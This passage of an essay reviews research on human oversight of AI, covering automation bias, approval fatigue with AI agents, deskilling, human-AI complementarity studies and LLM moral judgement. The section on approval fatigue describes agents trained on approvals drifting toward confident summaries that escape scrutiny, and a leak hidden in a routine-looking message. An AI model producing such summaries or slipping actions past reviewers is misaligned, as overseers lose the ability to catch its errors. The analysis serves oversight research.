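Warnings aimed at doubtful answers could avoid much of the harm of general scepticism. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to its average rating from three language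 models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

This is one of the better results for a remedy, though the margin of error means the effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how many physicians rejected good advice because the light was the wrong colour. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. If most of the improvement came from the light, the physicians caught more errors because other models had found them first. An error shared by all four models would get a green light.

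Reminders seem to achieve little. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students through the flight simulation, some alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference, and telling students that they must check every directive didn't help significantly. Having a second crew member made no difference either. The second person was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, but the result may still apply to hospitals, where a colleague who countersigns decisions also has other duties.

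Only explicit teaching about the two kinds of automation error had an effect. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is a good result for a few minutes of instruction, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training was slightly too strong. But the students still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

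The evidence that accountability reduces errors is mixed. In an experiment that Skitka and two colleagues published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Among professional pilots in a simulator, being made accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots already have their licences and lives at stake, so an experimenter can't add much pressure. Still, the result suggests that requiring a consultant's signature won't be enough to get careful checking in a hospital.

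### One person and a long run of approvals

These experiments asked people to judge one answer at a time, but an AI agent may ask its user to approve a long series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. Users who get many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem engineers call *approval fatigue*.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 300 times in a day. Reading each request carefully for two minutes would take ten hours. The user has other work, and probably adopted the agent to get through it faster. Spending five seconds on each request would take 25 minutes in total, but five seconds isn't long enough to understand a command that deletes a folder.

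In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. An overseer needs attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and they think long use of AI systems weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans and tool calls faster than anyone can follow.

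They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a confident, simple summary without reading further. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success and uses it in training, the next version of the agent will produce more such summaries, and users will scrutinise its work even less. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers train on approvals without checking whether they were deserved.

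Decades of experiments support the claim that people monitor reliable automation poorly. The evidence on AI agents is weaker, as Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on early research and developers' own accounts. For example, some experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it passed its tests. It is plausible that people take these shortcuts, but the accounts don't show how many errors went unnoticed.

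The evidence for the long-term decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment themselves. They cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a programmer has become worse at spotting a dangerous command. A direct test would track people who oversee agents over several months, plant errors at intervals, and compare these people with others who do the same work by hand. The feedback loop is also a prediction, based on how training works and on users' known preference for agreeable models, and the paper reports no measured case of it.

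They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent carries out actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that reading a log takes the same attention that users no longer have.

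Many of the proposed remedies try to direct reviewers' attention to the actions that matter most. A developer can decide in advance what the agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related changes into one review. If only 30 of the 300 actions needed approval, careful reading would take an hour. This works as long as the dangerous actions are among the 30. If an agent leaked data through a routine-looking message, the reviewer would never see it.

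An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are still attentive. To find out, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into real X-rays of luggage. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 60%, though with only 20 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

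Planted errors might even improve attention, since experiments suggest that people change how they use an aid more after seeing it fail than after seeing it work. But somebody has to write the errors and make sure that none goes into effect. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

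### Does the skill last?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But taking over needs more skill than routine operation, and the operator no longer gets the practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors would never have done.

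The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

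A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Skill loss may explain it, but the comparison was observational, so the patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also became much busier after AI was introduced, with 1,382 examinations in total, with and without AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

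Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection, so something other than AI may have lowered detection in both groups. Even if AI was responsible, three months of examinations can't show whether doctors had lost a skill or had got into the habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit they might drop after a week without it.

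In a randomised experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks in a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI.

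The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to the work of reviewing AI-written code. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who handed over the whole task scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas did about as well as the group without AI. But people chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious or able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a single session, so it shows that people learned less that day but not whether they would have caught up with more practice.

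Shen and Tamkin's result applies more to the later generations of operators Bainbridge described than to the first. An experienced doctor may lose some skill by relying on AI, though the colonoscopy figures leave that uncertain. A trainee who relies on it may never acquire the skill, yet will later have to supervise the system.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI. If the software raised detection by three percentage points, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it would leave three more patients per 1,000 with an undetected adenoma. Staff could practise on stored recordings instead of real patients. This would take time, but the hospital already knows what each patient had, so it could also check whether anyone's detection rate was falling. The bed committee has no set of known correct answers about fairness, so it could not measure whether years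 of reading software drafts had made its members worse at noticing an unfair rule.

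## When does a human with AI beat the better of the two alone?

A doctor who misses many of an AI's errors can still improve on the AI, as long as the doctor corrects more errors than he or she introduces. To find out whether people manage this, researchers have to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments with 370 results. Because the tasks were as different as classifying images and writing code, they converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

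| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

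The AI usually helped people. But on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The case for having machines propose and people judge relies on the result for creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The average for these tasks is positive, but its interval includes zero, so it doesn't show that pairs beat the better of the two alone. It also comes from only 34 of the 370 results. There is stronger evidence that pairs did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options.

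Even a clear gain on creation tasks would support only half of the proposal, because a committee choosing among twelve drafts is, by this definition, doing a decision task. The decision experiments don't match the committee's situation exactly, since in most of them the AI gave its own answer to the question, which drafting software doesn't have to do. The experiments also end three months after the release of GPT-4, so few of them can have involved a language model as good as the ones people use now.

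Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered more. One team used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%, better than either alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who worked on the meta-analysis, suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though these averages can't test that directly.

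A bias towards publishing successes probably doesn't explain the overall result, since it would have made pairs look better than they are. But the collection leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, and researchers may have chosen laboratory tasks that differ from ordinary work.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues think this is because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). They re-examined all 74 studies and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave any participants the right answer after each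 case.

Pairs averaged a g of 0.12 against the better party with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with pairs averaging 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This may be because people need to see which explanations came with right answers before they can tell a good explanation from one that is only persuasive.

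No experiment in the collection gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues still found the pattern after adjusting for the differences recorded in the original meta-analysis. They also point out that most studies averaged performance over the whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

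A hospital could give doctors this kind of feedback on forecasts of who will need a ventilator within a day, but not on whether a rule for allocating beds is fair.

### Different mistakes, and a way to tell who is right

The ventilator example from the beginning shows what a pair needs. The AI alone got 82 of 100 cases right and the doctor alone 75. When the two disagreed, the doctor stuck to the original answer in 15 cases, correctly in six and wrongly in nine. Starting from the AI's score, that accounts for the pair's result:

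82 + 6 − 9 = 79

The doctor and the AI were both wrong in only eight cases, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 92. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses this ceiling as a stricter standard for a pair and proves that picking one party's answer in each case can never beat it. Averaging two numerical estimates can do better, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the doctor expects a patient to stay four days, the AI expects eight and the patient stays six, their average is right although both were wrong.

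For yes-or-no questions, W and R are again the numbers of cases where only the person is right and where only the AI is right (10 and 17 in the ventilator example). Suppose the person keeps the original answer in a share s of the first group and a share u of the second, and never changes an answer on which the two agree. The pair then beats the AI when

W × s > R × u

and beats the person when

R × (1 − u) > W × (1 − s)

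These conditions suggest another reason why pairs do better when the person is stronger. Suppose a person keeps 85% of their right answers and 60% of their wrong ones when the AI disagrees. In the ventilator example, the pair would get about 80 cases right, fewer than the AI's 82. If the scores were swapped, so that the person alone got 82 right and the AI 75, the same habits would give the pair about 83, more than either alone. Favouring their own answers does a person little harm when those answers are usually the better ones, so stronger people could do better in pairs without being better at deciding whom to trust.

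### Why confidence isn't enough

When a person and an AI disagree, following whoever is more confident can, in some settings, be less accurate overall than relying on either one alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general result about fixed rules that turn two parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate party in any possible setting, it must always follow the same party, except where the other is completely certain. The proof assumes that both parties' probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when a party says 90%, the answer is yes in 90% of those cases.

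Here is an invented example of how confidence can mislead.

| Cases | Doctor's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases where the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Following whichever of a doctor and an AI is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose each gives a 90% chance of yes in 100 cases, of which 90 are yes, and a 40% chance in 20 cases, of which eight are yes. Each alone gets 102 of the 120 cases right. They disagree in 20 cases, and the answer in all of them is no. Following the more confident party means answering yes in those 20, so it gets only 92 cases right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. The doctor knows how often a 90% forecast comes true in general, but not how often it comes true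 when the AI's forecast is 40%.

The theorem shows that each such rule fails in some setting, not that such rules usually fail. You can't tell from the probabilities alone whether you are in that setting, but you can from a record of past disagreements. Anybody who kept such a record here would learn to answer no whenever the two disagree, and would get 112 cases right. Independence also helps, which is why a majority of jurors who judge independently can be more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI reading the same scan will make independent mistakes.

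The exception for certainty suggests a cautious arrangement in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure isn't enough for a guarantee, because that 95% may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate how different the two parties' mistakes have to be. They use the correlation between the parties' errors, which is 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same cases and about 0.2 in the ventilator example. They argue that when the correlation is above a certain threshold, no rule that uses only the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better party. Their proof assumes that the evidence each party sees follows bell curves of equal width, and it doesn't cover discussions in which the parties reach a new answer.

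The formula for the threshold holds only for parties who are right only slightly more than half the time, yet Guo and colleagues illustrate it with accuracies of 75% and 80%. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, their full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Their data are better evidence for the general idea than the formula is. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that classified images, combining the two by computer gained 4.2 percentage points on average for pairings below the threshold, and 0.3 points, which could be chance, for the rest.

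People may not know how accurate a new model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person in this position can still be sure of benefiting if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the person's. The guarantee is only of augmentation, meaning that the pair does better than the person alone.

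In practice, human and AI errors mostly went in the same direction. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 models with human forecasters and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. They then tried different prompts, such as telling the model to argue against the usual view or to predict and correct people's errors. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative.

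### Seven clinical studies, counted case by case

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) count who was right at each stage in seven medical studies. Clinicians first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The paper defines *human correction* to mean that the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the person against it. In the table, this means that correct overrides outnumber incorrect ones.

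| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Right overrides of the AI | Wrong overrides of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
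| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians with AI did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In those three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the spinal X-rays. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians. With the knee scans, clinicians gained 202 correct answers by overriding the AI and lost 238. They lost a net ten more by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. With the AI, they therefore got 46 fewer of the 1,548 answers right than the AI did alone.

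Some of these results are close. In the study of small-bowel inflammation, out of 4,480 answers, the pair got 21 fewer right than the AI did. The pair would have beaten the AI by accepting 22 more of its correct answers.

Only the colorectal and spinal studies used a real AI system, while the other five used simulated ones. Complementarity depends on how far the clinicians' mistakes overlap with the AI's, so a simulation can mislead if it gets different cases wrong from a real product. Both studies of real systems found complementarity, but two studies are too few to show that real systems do better than simulated ones, and the spinal study covered only 288 decisions.

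Campagner and colleagues also present a theorem with exact conditions for complementarity. The condition for beating the AI amounts to this:

right overrides − wrong overrides > agreed right answers spoiled − agreed wrong answers corrected

The pair beats the AI when it corrects more of the AI's answers than it spoils. This is true by definition in any data, so it can't predict whether a hospital's doctors will succeed, but it can show where a gain came from. In the colorectal study, the pair got 359 more cases right than the clinicians alone. Switching to the AI's answer corrected 827 of the clinicians' mistakes and spoiled 540 of their right answers, a net gain of 287. The other 72 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed and the clinician then changed the answer, so they can't come from choosing well between the two.

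Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's efforts to correct it. But in those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91% of the time, so they had hardly stopped correcting it. The problem seems instead to be that they also kept their answer 59 to 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Clinicians in the colorectal study switched more readily. This was worthwhile because, although they kept only 64% of their right answers, they also kept only 23% of their wrong ones.

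### Why experts misjudge advice

These clinicians rejected a lot of good advice, while the doctors in other experiments followed bad advice. Both findings can be true, because the same doctor can give advice too little weight overall and still accept some of it when it is wrong. Experiments on automation bias supply many wrong answers to see who accepts them, so they reveal less about how people treat right ones.

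Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, while giving them contextual information did. According to the researchers, the predictions didn't help because radiologists gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

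Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading alone puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour, and so does the AI's. If the two readings were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1. But if both are based on the same shadow in the image, the second adds almost nothing and the odds stay near 3 to 1, so a radiologist who treats them as independent will be too confident.

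Giving the AI too little weight does harm when the radiologist and the AI disagree. Suppose the radiologist puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, and the AI has separate evidence that puts them at 9 to 1 against. The combined odds should be 3 to 1 against. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as only 3 to 1 against will end up undecided. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, describes the same neglect of AI advice in the radiologists' data.

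People may give the AI more weight once they have worked with it for a while. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, and others almost none.

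These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it. Patients' death rates stayed the same, but they are a crude way to detect a modest change in the number of correct diagnoses.

### A pair that did better

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer successes. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for three products. Unsold stock cost money, and running out lost sales. A standard formula recommended how much to order, and a language model could follow the recommendation or depart from it. For each product, the researchers randomly assigned the player one of three ways of working.

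| Who decides | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

People advised by the language model scored about 10% higher than the model alone or people without it, whichever did better. The people without the model still had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done unaided. Giving occasional guidance worked less well than deciding every order, though Baek and colleagues think a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change that.

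The players added value by noticing factors the model had not accounted for. Some shipments never arrived, but the model sometimes still counted them as stock on its way, so players ordered more than it recommended. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and reacted to sudden jumps in demand. After every order they saw how much customers had wanted to buy, feedback of a kind that most earlier experiments lacked.

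A higher average doesn't prove that any individual gained from combining their own judgement with the AI's. Weak players might simply copy the model while strong players ignore it, so that nobody beats both the model and their own unaided score. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly. Instead they derived a minimum for the share who gained:

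share who gained ≥ F(t) − G(t)

A person gains from the model's advice if they score higher with it than they would alone and higher than the model does alone. Suppose the higher of those two alternatives is at most 0.5 for 80% of people, but only 30% score that low with the advice. Then at least 50% must have gained. The same subtraction gives a minimum for any cutoff score, so the researchers used the cutoff that gave the highest minimum. They found that at least 30 to 60% of people gained, depending on the product.

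The average gain per person was clear for only one of the three products. For the blazer, where the model alone did very well, the estimated gain was slightly negative, though that could be due to chance.

### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their two mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This avoids asking people to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer, which they find hard.

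Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and its records show that 700 are of a kind the AI reads well.

| | 700 clear scans | 300 unclear scans | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98% | 70% | 896 |
| Doctors alone | 92% | 85% | 899 |
| AI reads the clear scans, doctors the rest | 98% | 85% | 941 |

The hospital beats both alternatives even though no doctor sees the AI's answer, and its doctors read 300 scans instead of 1,000. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem, because the hospital knows more than how confident each party is. It also has records of how each performs on each kind of scan. Researchers have trained systems on such records to decide which cases to pass to a person, an approach called "learning to defer".

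However, nobody looks at the 14 clear scans that the AI gets wrong. If the AI also misjudges which scans are clear, or a new scanner makes the old records unreliable, the number of errors could rise unnoticed. The hospital would therefore need doctors to read a random sample of the AI's cases. It might also decide that a doctor should judge some patients' scans for reasons other than accuracy.

A hospital can also divide the work within each case, for instance by having software measure a tumour and a doctor choose the treatment. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average g compared with the better of the two alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so this arrangement remains largely untested.

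### What changes as the AI gets stronger

Suppose the ventilator software improves from 82% to 95% accuracy while the doctor stays at 75%. Both might now be right in 73 of 100 cases, only the AI in 22, only the doctor in two, and neither in three. A doctor with the same habits would now get about 85 right, up from 79, but the pair would be ten points behind the AI instead of three. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across experiments. Where the AI was stronger, it helped people more, but the pair did worse than the AI alone.

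Even a doctor who always knew whether to trust the AI could now add only two points. To beat the AI while still keeping 60% of the right answers, the doctor would have to keep fewer than one in 18 of the wrong ones. The clinicians in all seven medical studies were far worse than this at judging the AI.

Assigning cases doesn't guarantee that doctors will keep their share of the work either. If a new version of the scan-reading software got 88% of the unclear scans right, the AI alone would score 950, more than the 941 from dividing the scans. The hospital would then need to find a smaller group of scans on which doctors were still better, and there might not be one. It should repeat the comparison whenever the software changes, because last year's best division of labour may now lead to avoidable misdiagnoses.

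Doctors may keep an advantage for longer where they have information the software lacks. Even a better model can't detect from an X-ray that the patient has become breathless since it was taken. The advantage lasts only until somebody gives the software the same information, and a hospital that cares about accuracy has good reason to do so.

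## Is human ethical judgement better than the machine's, and does it stay independent?

Moral judgements can't be checked against an established set of correct answers, as software that reads hospital scans can, and experts can't supply one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from an ethicist's verdicts on practice cases. It needed one definite answer to each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical frameworks.

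### Four substitutes for an answer key

Researchers who compare the moral judgement of people and machines therefore have to measure something other than correctness.

| Measure | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | The system can predict common verdicts | That those verdicts are right |
| Readers' preference | People find the advice useful or convincing | That they would do right by following it |
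| Stability under irrelevant changes | The verdict doesn't depend on wording or layout | That a steady verdict is a good one |
| Quality of reasons | The system finds the considerations that experts find | That it weighs them well, or that they led to its verdict |

Testing whether a judge's verdicts are stable can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If a judge calls a rule for allocating beds fair on Monday and unfair on Tuesday, and only the order of its paragraphs has changed, one of the verdicts must be wrong whichever moral theory is true. But passing the test doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge who called every rule unfair would also pass.

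### Agreement with people

How closely a model's moral judgements agree with people's depends on how researchers calculate agreement. Suppose people rate three actions 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is perfect, yet two of the three ratings are two points off. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a real case, in which GPT-4o and an earlier OpenAI model predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to predict higher ratings for good actions than people gave, and lower ratings for bad ones.

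An average also hides disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) preserves that disagreement by comparing the share of "acceptable" verdicts given by people with the share given by models. The researchers took 1,618 personal disputes, with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked ten models about each dispute as many times as people had judged it.

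The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly all the commenters agreed, but grew to about 34 points when they were almost evenly split. For example, 55% of people might find an action acceptable while a model calls it acceptable in 89% of its answers. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap only slightly. Models and people therefore agreed least on the kind of question a bed committee would spend its time on.

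Russo and colleagues also used software to identify the moral values that each explanation mentioned. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

This shows what a hospital might lose by replacing a varied group of people with one model, but not that a model considers fewer values than one person does. Each set of human answers came from many commenters, and any one of them probably had only a few values in mind. The gap also depends on how people use the model. When Russo and colleagues gave it sets of values that people had mentioned in similar disputes, its verdicts moved much closer to the human ones.

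More capable models may agree with people less about morality. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models treated cruelty and unfairness as more serious than people did, and disloyalty and disobedience as less serious. Within each company's range, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and none of the models was released after spring 2025. Measuring agreement also can't show whether a model's move away from average opinion is a moral error or an improvement.

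### Advice that readers prefer

Models do well when people rate their advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings because the column's dilemmas are difficult.

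The raters in that experiment were members of the public, who might miss a flaw that an ethicist would notice. Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and their raters included MBA students and 17 ethics experts, among them academics and clergy. The raters didn't know who had written each piece of advice. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would affect the ratings less.

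GPT-4's advice scored an average of 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale of usefulness, a difference that could be chance. Raters who had to choose between two pieces of advice picked GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made that comparison, so they may have had no real preference.

Matching the style was a sensible precaution. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to the model's writing style.

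People are also more willing to take a machine's advice once they have read it. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 72.6% said in advance that they would rather ask a human expert than an AI. Among those who read both pieces of advice and knew their sources, 53.2% found the human's more useful, compared with 46.3% when the sources were not given. The first figure measures whom people would prefer to ask, while the other two measure which advice they found more useful. Someone can find a machine's advice excellent and still prefer to ask a person, for instance because a person can answer for it.

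None of this shows that the advice was right. A model that writes well could give bad advice that readers like. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the psychologist Maximilian Maier warns people not to rely uncritically on models whose answers "superficially appear compelling". His research tested whether models' answers are consistent.

### Changes that should not matter

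Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in each version. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is close to chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13% of disputes when they read the same text again.

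Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of the models' verdicts, mostly in ambiguous disputes. Some retellings kept the first person and others used the third, but all of them dropped the forum's own language. The verdicts may therefore have changed because of the missing forum language as well as the new point of view.

How the question was asked mattered even more. When the researchers moved the instructions, or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. Two hospitals could put the same case to the same model and get different answers because their software suppliers arranged the request differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about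 which moral choices models prefer are unreliable.

Some newer models give steadier judgements. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each situation, such as buying a pedigree puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". The smallest models' ratings changed most. In one of them, a positive emotion raised the rating by an average of 1.21 points out of 7, and a negative one lowered it by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. On another set of questions, the added emotion reversed a model's ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

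Models can also show *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second experiment with 490 people confirmed this. It also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, were biased towards answering "no" however the researchers phrased the question, while people were not.

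Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested for omission bias by asking about two versions of each situation. In one example, a friend could put down a badly injured deer that is suffering. In one version the friend waits for your instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless you intervene.

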